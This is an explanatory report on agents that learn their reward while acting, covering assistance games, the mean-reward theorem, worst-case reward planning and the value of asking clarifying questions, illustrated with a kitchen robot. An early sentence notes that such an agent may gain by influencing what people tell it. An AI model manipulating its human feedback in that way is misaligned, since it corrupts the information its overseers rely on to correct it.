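# Agents that learn about their reward while acting, and what they do that fixed-reward agents do not

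## What does it mean for an agent to learn its reward from the environment?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program or a thermostat. Designers usually specify an agent's goal with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. The agent then acts to make the expected total of those numbers large. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "standard model" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly.

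Designers can instead give the agent a set of candidate reward functions, and the agent must learn, while acting, which one describes what some person wants. Such an agent may ask before acting, hold back and watch, or let someone switch it off. It may also gain by influencing what people tell it. Which of these happens, if any, depends on the decision problem.

### States, actions, rewards

For a robot that clears a kitchen after dinner, the state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the glasses are, whether the dishwasher is open, and where the robot stands. The actions are what the robot can do, such as lifting, carrying or waiting. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. When the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of planning.

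Suppose a robot's reward function gives +1 for each glass that reaches the dishwasher and -5 for each one that breaks. If the robot carries four glasses in one trip, it has a 90% chance of delivering them all, for +4, and a 10% chance of breaking them all, for -20. The expected total is 0.9 × 4 - 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. Four separate trips without breakage earn 4, so the robot makes four trips unless the reward function also penalizes time. For longer tasks, designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that they count for less.

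That calculation takes the +1 and the -5 as given. A fixed-reward agent treats nothing it observes as evidence about what its reward function should be. This includes an ordinary reinforcement learner, even one that starts out not knowing which actions earn reward. It learns how to collect the rewards it receives, but it cannot learn whether those rewards are the right ones.

### Three versions of one decision

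There is also a pile of old papers on the kitchen table, which the robot can throw out or leave alone. Throwing it out is worth +10 if the owner wants it gone and -20 if she was keeping something in it. Leaving it is worth 0. The robot assigns probability 0.8 to the first possibility and 0.2 to the second. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) What the robot should do depends on how it treats that uncertainty.

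- With a known, fixed reward, there is no uncertainty. The designers wrote down +10 for throwing the pile out, so the robot throws it out. If the owner shouts from the next room, the shout may affect what the robot can get done, but it has no bearing on what the pile is worth.
- With an uncertain reward and nothing to observe about it, the robot has the 0.8 and the 0.2 and will never have anything better. The owner is away, nobody has marked the papers, and she will never react in a way the robot can see. Throwing the pile out is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = +4 on average, so out it goes.
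- With an uncertain reward and something to observe about it, the probabilities are the same, but the owner is next door. She could answer a question, or she might walk in and leaf through the papers.

A robot that will get no more evidence about its reward behaves just like a robot whose designers told it that throwing out the pile is worth +4. Russell makes the general point that when nothing can resolve an agent's uncertainty about its objective, the agent can average over the possibilities and treat the result as a definite objective, but that this step is invalid when further evidence may arrive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the averaging claim for a robot that has stopped receiving observations. Uncertainty about reward can therefore change what an agent does only if evidence could reduce that uncertainty.

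An observation is *reward information* if its probability depends on which reward function is true. In the rest of this report, a *reward-learning agent* is an agent that is uncertain about its reward function and updates on reward information while it acts.

### How a glance at a sheet of paper becomes evidence

The probabilities that the agent gives to the candidate reward functions are its belief. The belief before an observation is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. Write $\theta$ for the unknown that fixes the reward function, here "wants it gone" or "wants to keep it", and $o$ for an observation. Bayes' rule connects the two beliefs:

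$$P(\theta \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The term $P(o \mid \theta)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the observation if $\theta$ were true.

Suppose the owner walks in, pulls a sheet from the pile, reads it and puts it back. The robot assumes that she would put it back with probability 0.9 if she is keeping the papers and 0.3 if she wants them gone. The probability of "keep" rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. Throwing out the pile now has an expected value of about -2.9, so the robot leaves it alone. If she had dropped the sheet in the bin instead, the probability of "keep" would have fallen to about 0.03 and the expected value would have risen to about +9.

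The 0.9 and the 0.3 did not come from the robot's camera. They came from its human model, the assumption about how a person with given preferences chooses. Without such a model the robot sees a woman moving paper around and learns nothing about what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour in this way, as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. In simplified form their model is

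$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of whatever the choice stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. If one of two options is better by 2 units and $\beta$ is 1, the person takes it about 88 percent of the time. As $\beta$ grows, mistakes disappear.

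When $\beta = 0$, the agent's human model assumes that the person chooses at random, whatever the reward function is. Each choice is then equally likely under every candidate reward function, so the posterior equals the prior and the agent learns nothing from watching the person. Whether an agent can learn about its reward therefore depends partly on its human model, as well as on its environment. An agent also can't learn if its prior gives one reward function probability 1. No observation can change that probability, so the agent acts as a fixed-reward agent even if it performs Bayesian updates.

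A robot can learn about its reward from the results of actions it never saw. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at the entrance of a house. Somebody had to make an effort to line them up, so a robot that arrives an hour later can still infer that somebody cares about tidy shoes. In this sense, a robot can learn its reward "from the environment" as well as from people. The inference still depends on a model of what people do, since the arrangement is evidence only because a person probably made it.

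### The reward as a hidden part of the state

All of this fits into an existing framework, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent cannot see part of the state. A robot with a blocked camera faces a POMDP because it has to act on probabilities about where the glasses are. We can model uncertainty about the reward in the same way, by making $\theta$ a hidden part of the state. The agent can then plan with its belief about $\theta$ much as it would with its belief about the glasses, and it may give up a little reward now to have a better belief later.

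In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built an assistant on this idea, using a model they called a hidden-goal MDP. The model is a collection of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal the user might have. In each episode, the assistant is in one of these MDPs but doesn't know which, because it fully observes the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal. After each user action, it multiplies the probability of every goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to one. The assistant starts by assuming that the user is nearly rational, with better actions more likely, and corrects this assumption as it gathers data on the actual person.

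One of their tests was a simulated kitchen with eight recipes and ingredients behind cupboard doors. Twelve computer science graduate students cooked in it while the assistant guessed which dish they were making and helped by opening doors, fetching and mixing. With the better of two versions of the assistant, the students took 1,175 actions to make dishes that would have taken 3,188 without help. The other version saved fewer actions because it tended to wait until it considered one dish much more likely than the rest.

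Fern and colleagues barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring can't be undone, so part of its caution in this test came from the designers and not from its uncertainty about the goal. The rule that scored its actions also assumed that all doubt about the goal would vanish after one step, so actions got no credit for the information they would bring. The assistant learned the goal from whatever the user happened to do, but had no reason to seek out more information. An agent that updates its belief about the reward therefore does not necessarily plan to improve that belief. Fern and colleagues note that adding some look-ahead search would let an assistant handle questions, but they did not test this.

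### The assistance game

In Fern and colleagues' model the user is part of the environment, someone who behaves in a certain way whether or not an assistant is there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the user into a second player. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now usually goes by the name of assistance game. (In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell draws a finer line and calls CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games.) The formal object is a tuple:

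$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of world states: the pile, the bin, the positions of owner and robot. Both players see the current state.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ. Each player sees what the other does.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
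- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, $\theta$, stays the same throughout the game, and only the human observes it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward function. There is one for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the distribution from which the starting state and $\theta$ come. Both players know it, and it supplies the robot's prior.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

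The game begins with a draw of the starting state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions, the shared reward follows, and the state changes. In the definition, both players "receive" the reward, meaning that it counts towards the score. The robot can't observe the reward, because its policy takes as input only the states and actions so far.

The score itself is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write it, for a pair of policies and a game of $T$ steps (here $T$ is a number, no longer the transition rule), as

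$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over $\theta$ as well as over chance events in the world. The robot's policy cannot depend on $\theta$ directly, so it can do well across many possible owners only if its actions depend on what the owner does. The robot therefore needs no added bonus for learning. The owner needs none for teaching either, since she shares the score and a better-informed robot raises it.

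This game reduces to a POMDP in two ways, which rest on different assumptions about the person. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best reply is a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best *pair* of policies also reduces to a POMDP, whose hidden state combines the world state and $\theta$. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. But an optimal pair is what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance. Actual owners have not agreed on a code with their robots, a gap that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

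The basic game is also limited to one person who knows exactly what she wants and doesn't change her mind. Researchers are still working on variants. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated play in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only her actions.

### Wanting her to have coffee

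An agent that learns a human's reward should not copy that reward as its own. A robot can infer from a person's morning behaviour that she wants coffee, using inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for recovering a reward function from behaviour. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that studies someone's morning routine and then washes its own face. The owner would prefer a robot that makes the coffee while she washes her face.

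The assistance game avoids this because its state includes both players. As Rohin Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter, summarising Russell's work, the reward function can then assign value to the human drinking coffee and none to the robot drinking it. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and only its belief about $\theta$ changes. The phrase "an agent that learns its reward" is therefore a little loose. At this level of description, the robot has a fixed objective too, which matters when asking whether a fixed-reward agent could do the same things.

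Russell states the same design as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. An earlier version, in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, uses the term "human values" and adds that the machine may never become completely certain of them. Shah matches each principle to a piece of the game: the shared reward function, the parameter that only the human sees, and the robot's inference from her actions. Russell says the main difference from the standard model is that preference information flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is operating. In the kitchen, the owner provides that information by putting the sheet back on the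 pile. If the robot can expect no such information, it is left with its average of +4.

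## Why does uncertainty about the reward change nothing if nothing can be learned?

The robot that expects to hear nothing from the owner throws out the pile because the average reward for doing so is +4. The same reasoning applies to any number of candidate reward functions and to tasks of any length.

### The mean-reward theorem

Suppose an agent gives probability $P(\theta)$ to each candidate reward function $R_\theta$ and picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Write $h$ for a complete history, meaning everything the agent sees and does from start to finish, and $R_\theta(h)$ for the total reward of that history if $\theta$ is true. The mean reward function weights each candidate by its probability:

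$$\bar{R}(h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, R_\theta(h)$$

If nothing the agent will ever observe gives information about $\theta$, its best policy is also the best policy for an agent that is certain its reward function is $\bar{R}$.

To prove this, start with the expected reward of some policy $\pi$:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \theta)\, R_\theta(h)$$

If no observation bears on $\theta$, each history is equally likely whichever $\theta$ is true, so $P(h \mid \pi, \theta)$ is just $P(h \mid \pi)$. That factor no longer depends on $\theta$, and we can swap the two sums:

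$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, R_\theta(h) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar{R}(h)$$

The last expression is what $\pi$ would earn on average if $\bar{R}$ were the known reward function. The equality holds for every policy, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order.

The proof uses only the linearity of expectation, so it holds regardless of how many candidate reward functions there are, how much they differ, or how evenly the agent spreads its probability over them.

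In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for MDPs. They collected the values of a policy at all states into one vector:

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R$$

Here $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $R$ is the vector of rewards. For a given policy the matrix is fixed, so the value at each state is a weighted sum of rewards, and averaging over $R$ gives the same weighted sum with each reward replaced by its average. The theorem lets a machine that learns a task from an expert's demonstrations avoid a hard optimisation over all the reward functions that might explain the expert.

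Their own statement is broader, covering the agent's shortfall against the best policy for the true reward, with the shortfalls at different states combined by any $p$-norm. The proof works for the plain sum of shortfalls ($p = 1$), but the claim can fail for the square root of the sum of squares ($p = 2$), because the average of square roots is generally not the square root of the average. The result about expected reward still holds.

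### Same average, bigger stakes

No possible owner values the removal of the pile at +4, since she either gains 10 or loses 20.

The outcomes can be spread further apart while the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If throwing the pile out is worth +100 or -380, the average is 80 - 76 = +4. If it is worth +1,000 or -3,980, the average is 800 - 796 = +4. The robot throws the pile out each time, even though in the last case it has a one-in-five chance of a loss almost two hundred times as large as in the original example.

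The size of the possible mistake does change. One way to measure it is regret, the gap between what the agent earns on average and what a reference agent would earn if it knew the truth from the start. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that never directly see their reward, points out that replacing an unseen reward by its expected value preserves expected reward but not regret. In the original pile example, the reference agent earns 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it leaves the pile alone when the owner is keeping the papers. The robot earns 4, so its regret is 4. With the widest outcomes, the regret is 796. If we replace the reward by its average before calculating regret, the pile is worth +4 to the reference agent too, and the regret is zero in both cases, so a designer who looks only at the averaged problem would see no difference between them.

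This makes uncertainty about the reward a poor predictor of caution. On the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that people who expect an uncertain agent to act conservatively are really thinking of an agent that expects to find out more. He suggests measuring how far the agent expects its belief to move over the next $m$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{belief at } t+m \,\|\, \text{belief at } t\big)\right]$$

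The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the agent expects its beliefs not to change, this quantity is zero however unsure the agent is. Rohin Shah replied that he talks about uncertainty because a distribution over reward functions is what a programmer would add to the code. He agreed, however, that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn.

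Expected information gain is still an imperfect measure, because a belief can change without changing the decision. The robot throws the pile out whenever the probability of "keep" is below one third. An observation that could only shift this probability between 0.15 and 0.25 carries information, but the robot would throw the pile out with or without it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell use a measure closer to the decision. They treat learning as a decision problem over the agent's knowledge, and split the value of a situation into the value of the information gathered and the value of the physical situation under the prior. For a robot with nothing to learn, only the value under the prior is left.

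### Learn first, act afterwards

Many designs have a period of learning followed by a period of use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a version of this in their 2016 paper on the assistance game. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and receives no further observations about its reward, so the mean-reward theorem applies. They show in Theorem 2 that the robot's best deployment policy maximises reward for the mean $\theta$ under its final belief, and they describe this as a straightforward extension of Ramachandran and Amir's result. In their example, $\theta$ is the human's preference for paperclips over staples, and a robot that has narrowed $\theta$ to between 0 and 1/3 acts as though $\theta$ were 1/6.

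The paper's wording is correct only if the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is in the paper's example, because the reward at the mean $\theta$ then equals the mean reward. Otherwise the robot has to average the reward functions themselves.

Suppose the kitchen robot watches the owner for a week and ends with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. During that week it has reason to ask questions, and she has reason to show it things. The designers then switch it to deployment, which makes it a fixed-reward agent. The 0.2 is still stored, but only the expected reward of +4 affects what the robot does. Even if the owner runs in shouting as it lifts the pile, the robot does not treat that as evidence.

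Freezing the belief loses nothing if the owner is away for good, but if she is next door, the designers have thrown away evidence that was still available. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for training chatbots on people's ratings, has this two-phase structure in its basic form.

Learning more before deployment gives the robot a better average over the possible reward functions, which may well be useful. But the robot still acts on that average as if it were the known reward, so the missing behaviour doesn't return.

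### When the proof breaks down

The theorem requires that the agent will *never* learn about its reward, which is a stronger condition than having learned nothing yet. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a "delayed specification" game, where an agent acts under uncertainty for a while and then finds out the true reward function. Suppose the owner is unreachable tonight but will tell the robot tomorrow what she wants. Throwing the pile out tonight is worth +4 on average. Leaving it until tomorrow and then following her wishes is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus any loss from the delay. So the robot waits if that loss is less than 4, even though it can learn nothing tonight. The theorem doesn't apply here because the histories in its proof run to the end of the task, so they include tomorrow's message.

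The evidence can also come from the physical world rather than from a person. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a robot that must sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight, but does not know which metal is heavier. It can see every ball and bin but not which placements are correct, though it can find out by experimenting with a ball. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 balls, each correct placement earns 1, and the robot thinks either metal is equally likely to be the heavier. Under the mean reward function, every placement is worth 0.5, so the robot expects 50 whatever it does and has no reason to weigh anything. An agent that keeps the two hypotheses separate runs the experiment and then sorts all 100 correctly. Which metal is heavier affects both the reward and what the scales show, so $P(h \mid \pi, \theta)$ depends on $\theta$ and the sums can no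 longer be swapped. In the kitchen example, the evidence might be that the top sheet of the pile is a tax return.

An agent can therefore learn about a reward it never sees, but the theorem assumes that the agent gets no evidence about the reward at all. The same essay gives an extreme example in which two hypotheses assign different rewards to states that no experiment can tell apart. The two hypotheses have different best policies, and the agent can never learn from experience which one to follow.

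Averaging also needs a common scale. Adding the same constant to every history's reward under one candidate reward function changes no decisions, because every policy gains the same amount. Multiplying one candidate's rewards can change what an uncertain robot does. Suppose we triple the rewards under "keep", so that throwing the papers out has a reward of -60. A robot that knows the owner is keeping them behaves as before. But a robot that gives "keep" probability 0.2 now calculates an average reward of 8 - 12 = -4 for throwing them out, so it leaves the pile alone. The change of units affects its decision in the same way as a change of evidence would.

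Watching the owner's choices may not reveal the scale of the reward. In the Boltzmann model the reward appears only in the product $\beta\, r(c)$, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The scale therefore has to be assumed, and an agent that averages over possible rewards depends on that assumption.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent maximises *expected* reward. It still holds if the owner dislikes risk to her papers, because the reward function can include a larger penalty for losing them. But the agent itself can also be averse to uncertainty about which reward function is true. If it plans for the worst candidate, for example, it can no longer replace the candidates with their average, because the minimum of several rewards is not linear.

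### Planning for the worst reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this kind of planning deliberately. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, and the robot later meets some. Their proposal is that the robot should treat the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she was more likely to write a function $\tilde{w}$ if it would have led to good behaviour, by her true standards $w^*$, in the training environment $\tilde{M}$ she had in mind:

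$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take in training if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of that path, such as the squares of grass it crosses. This is the Boltzmann model again, with Alice choosing among reward functions. There was no lava in training, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot stays uncertain about that weight.

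That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If its prior for lava is centred on zero, the mean reward treats lava as neutral ground, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it when that is the shorter way. The paper's appendix makes the general point, that planning in expectation "is equivalent to planning with the mean". So the researchers sampled a set of weights from the robot's belief and had it choose a path that did well under the worst of them:

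$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In their main experiments they took the minimum separately at each step, which worked better. A sample then only has to contain the worst case for one type of terrain, whereas a minimum over the whole path needs one sample that is bad for every type at once.

The grid maps used in training had no lava, and the test maps had about 5%. Robots that planned with this method ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when no feature marked lava and the robots had only raw, 50-dimensional observations. The problem was much harder for every method when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could label a square of lava as the target.

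Worst-case planning depends awkwardly on which option is scored as zero. In the pile example, leaving the papers is worth 0 and throwing them out is worth +10 or -20, so the worst-case robot leaves them. We can describe the same preferences with throwing out as the zero point, so that leaving is worth -10 if she wants them gone and +20 if she is keeping them. The worst case is now -10 for leaving and 0 for throwing out, so the robot throws them out, even though the owner's preferences haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem and write that "rewards need a reference point". They compared three reference points, and setting the reward for the average features of the training runs to zero worked best. They think this was probably because their test maps resembled the training maps.

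They also admit that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as firmly as lava if it had never seen either. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing wrong objectives, but these experiments include none.

### Pressing a help button without learning anything

An agent can also plan for something between the average reward and the single worst candidate. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called $k$-of-$N$ to do this. The algorithm draws $N$ reward functions from the agent's belief, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those, then repeats with fresh draws. If $k = N$, the agent maximises average reward and the mean-reward theorem applies. With $k = 1$ and a large $N$, the agent plans for something close to the worst case.

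Even 1-of-2 changes what happens to the pile. The chance that at least one of two draws is "keep" is 1 - 0.8² = 0.36, so the value of throwing the pile out is 0.64 times the value of the good outcome plus 0.36 times the value of the bad one. Leaving it is still worth 0.

| If she wants it gone | If she is keeping it | Average reward | 1-of-2 value | What the 1-of-2 robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
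| +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | throws it out |
| +5 | 0 | +4 | +3.2 | throws it out |
| +10 | -20 | +4 | -0.8 | leaves it |
| +100 | -380 | +4 | -72.8 | leaves it |

The spread of the outcomes, which made no difference to the expected-reward robot, now decides the matter.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in a task with pictures of handwritten digits, and used the networks as samples from a belief about the reward. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. They then gave the agents pictures of clothes and letters, which the networks had not been trained on. When it computed its policy for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times more often than agents that each trusted a single network.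 Most of the letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", look like digits. When one policy had to serve all the clothing pictures together, the agent asked for help on only 29% of them, because a reward function that is bad for one picture need not be bad for the rest.

In a harder task, "ask for help only when it is available", higher digits earned a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong. Each input also included a signal showing whether help was available. When it was, asking earned 1/20, more than any wrong answer and less than any right one. When it wasn't, asking carried a penalty of 11/9, the same as the worst wrong answer. On the clothing pictures, the robust agents asked far more often than the others when help was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and instead chose low digits, which carried small penalties if wrong.

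This caution reduced performance on familiar pictures. When help was available and the policy was computed for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 agent named 84% of ordinary test digits correctly and asked for help on 10% of them. The 10-of-10 agent, which maximises the average, named 99% correctly and hardly ever asked for help.

In a small driving simulation, the agents had seen obstacles only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road itself, the agents that maximised average reward almost always drove at full speed, because speed on the road had always been rewarded. The more robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road. All of this assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this a strong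 assumption that most practical uses would have to relax.

The agents asked for help because the networks' reward estimates were similar for asking and different for every other action. In a variant of the first task, with some noise in the rewards, the researchers trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. The networks then had not learned that asking for help gives a steady reward, and making the agent more robust no longer made it more cautious. "Ask for help" was also just the researchers' name for the eleventh action. The agent received only an index and a small, dependable reward, with no answer to its request, so it would know no more about a picture of a boot after seeing it a thousand times than after seeing it once.

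## When will the agent ask a question, and which one?

If the owner is next door, the kitchen robot can ask her whether she wants the papers gone. Suppose she always answers truthfully. With probability 0.8 she says yes, and the robot throws the pile out for +10. With probability 0.2 she says no, and the robot leaves it for 0. The robot's expected reward if it asks is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 4 if it throws the pile out straight away. Her answer raises the expected reward by 4, so the robot asks if the penalty for asking is less than 4.

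Asking a question interrupts the owner, which may annoy her, and delays the work. In an assistance game, she and the robot share the same reward, so both lower the robot's reward as well as hers.

### The value of a question

For any question $q$ with possible answers $y$ and cost $c(q)$, the calculation is

$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(a)] \;-\; c(q)$$

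The value of information from a question is the expected reward of the best action after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best action now. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is above zero.

Before subtracting any reward the agent gives up by asking, the value of information is never negative. The agent could ask the question, ignore the answer and take $a^*$, the best action under its current beliefs. Its expected reward would be the same as if it hadn't asked, because the updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the original belief. Choosing the best action after each answer does at least as well. If $a^*$ remains the best action after every possible answer, the value is zero.

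Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove the same result under two conditions. The agent must have the same actions available before and after the question, and the question must change only what the agent knows. If the recycling van leaves while the owner is thinking, the agent should subtract that loss from the value of the answer.

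A fixed-reward agent that gets +4 for throwing out the pile never gives up reward to ask what the owner wants. It might give up some reward to ask where the bin is, because knowing that affects how much reward it can collect.

How much reward the reward-learning robot should give up to ask a question depends on the spread of possible outcomes, which made no difference to a robot that could learn nothing. A truthful answer removes all the regret of acting without one, so it is worth 4 in the original example and 796 when throwing out the pile is worth +1,000 or -3,980.

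Unreliable answers are worth less. If the owner answers correctly with probability $p$ and the robot does what she says, its expected reward is 8$p$ - 4(1 - $p$) = 12$p$ - 4. With $p$ = 0.9 that is 6.8, compared with 4 if it doesn't ask, so the answer is worth 2.8. With $p$ = 2/3 the expected reward is also 4, so asking gains nothing. An answer that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing either, because it shifts the robot's belief too little to change what the robot does.

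### More information is not always more useful

Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the owner prefers tea or coffee, and thinks each equally likely. Her answer would give it one bit of information, the amount gained from any question with two equally likely answers. Her answer about the papers would give it only about 0.72 bits, because it already has a good guess. A robot that chooses the most informative question would therefore ask about tea while standing over the pile. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give a similar example, in which a recruiter could ask a candidate about relocating or about coffee and tea.

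Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty. This is easier to calculate than the value of information because it doesn't depend on how the agent will use the information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the truth instead of the task reward.

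### Asking now, later or after acting

The robot can wait to ask when it is unsure whether the owner wants the papers. Clearing the glasses is worthwhile either way, so it can do that first and ask when it reaches the table, if it still needs to.

Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 1, so asking now gives 8 - 1 = 7. Suppose also a 30% chance that the owner will come in and deal with the pile herself while the robot is busy with the glasses. Waiting to ask then gives 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.3. But if there is also a 10% chance that she will go out before the robot can ask, waiting gives 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 7, the same as asking now.

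Some questions only arise once an agent has started a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that clarifying the instructions in advance raised GPT-5's success rate from 57.6% to 68.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 55.5%. When a simulated user instead gave feedback on failed attempts and the agent tried again, the rates rose to 73.0% and 72.7%. This comparison is biased toward late clarification, because the simulated user could see how the attempt had failed. Retrying with only binary feedback also helped, raising Kimi's rate to 62.3%.

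*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a detail can search the records for it or ask the person. Having more independent work can make the agent ask sooner, probably because it can keep working while the question waits in the queue. Once it has no other work left, its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches.

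An agent can also act instead of asking first if the person can correct the result. Suppose the robot puts the papers in an open bin, and the owner loses only 2 by taking them out again. Throwing them out and letting her object is then worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than the 7 from asking first. With a shredder, the possible loss is still 20, so the robot should ask.

The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision that the agent faces at every moment. It assigns silence its own value because the agent can then observe more and decide later. It handles permission separately, so that permission depends on verified consent rather than the agent's guess about what the person would accept.

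### Robots that ask people to choose

In earlier work, robots often showed a person two ways of doing a task and asked which was better. One popular method, volume removal, searched for the question that would rule out the most reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proved that the best question by this standard is an absurd one, showing the person the same movement twice. The method worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other question. Even then, the robot might ask the person to choose between nearly identical arm speeds, such as 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

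Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain instead. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, and reward weights $\omega$, this is

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\, H(q \mid \omega, Q)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would find it hard to choose even though she knows her own preferences. The best questions are therefore hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. Showing the same movement twice scores zero, the lowest possible value.

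Fifteen people tested this in simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people tested it with a Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. But the robot still tried to learn the whole reward function, including parts that might never affect a decision.

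In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks questions during the task and chooses them by how the answers would affect its decisions. It first trains on many versions of the task, each with a different reward function. During the real task, it keeps a belief about which version it faces and can ask the person to choose between two actions. It asks when the expected gain in value from the answer exceeds a threshold.

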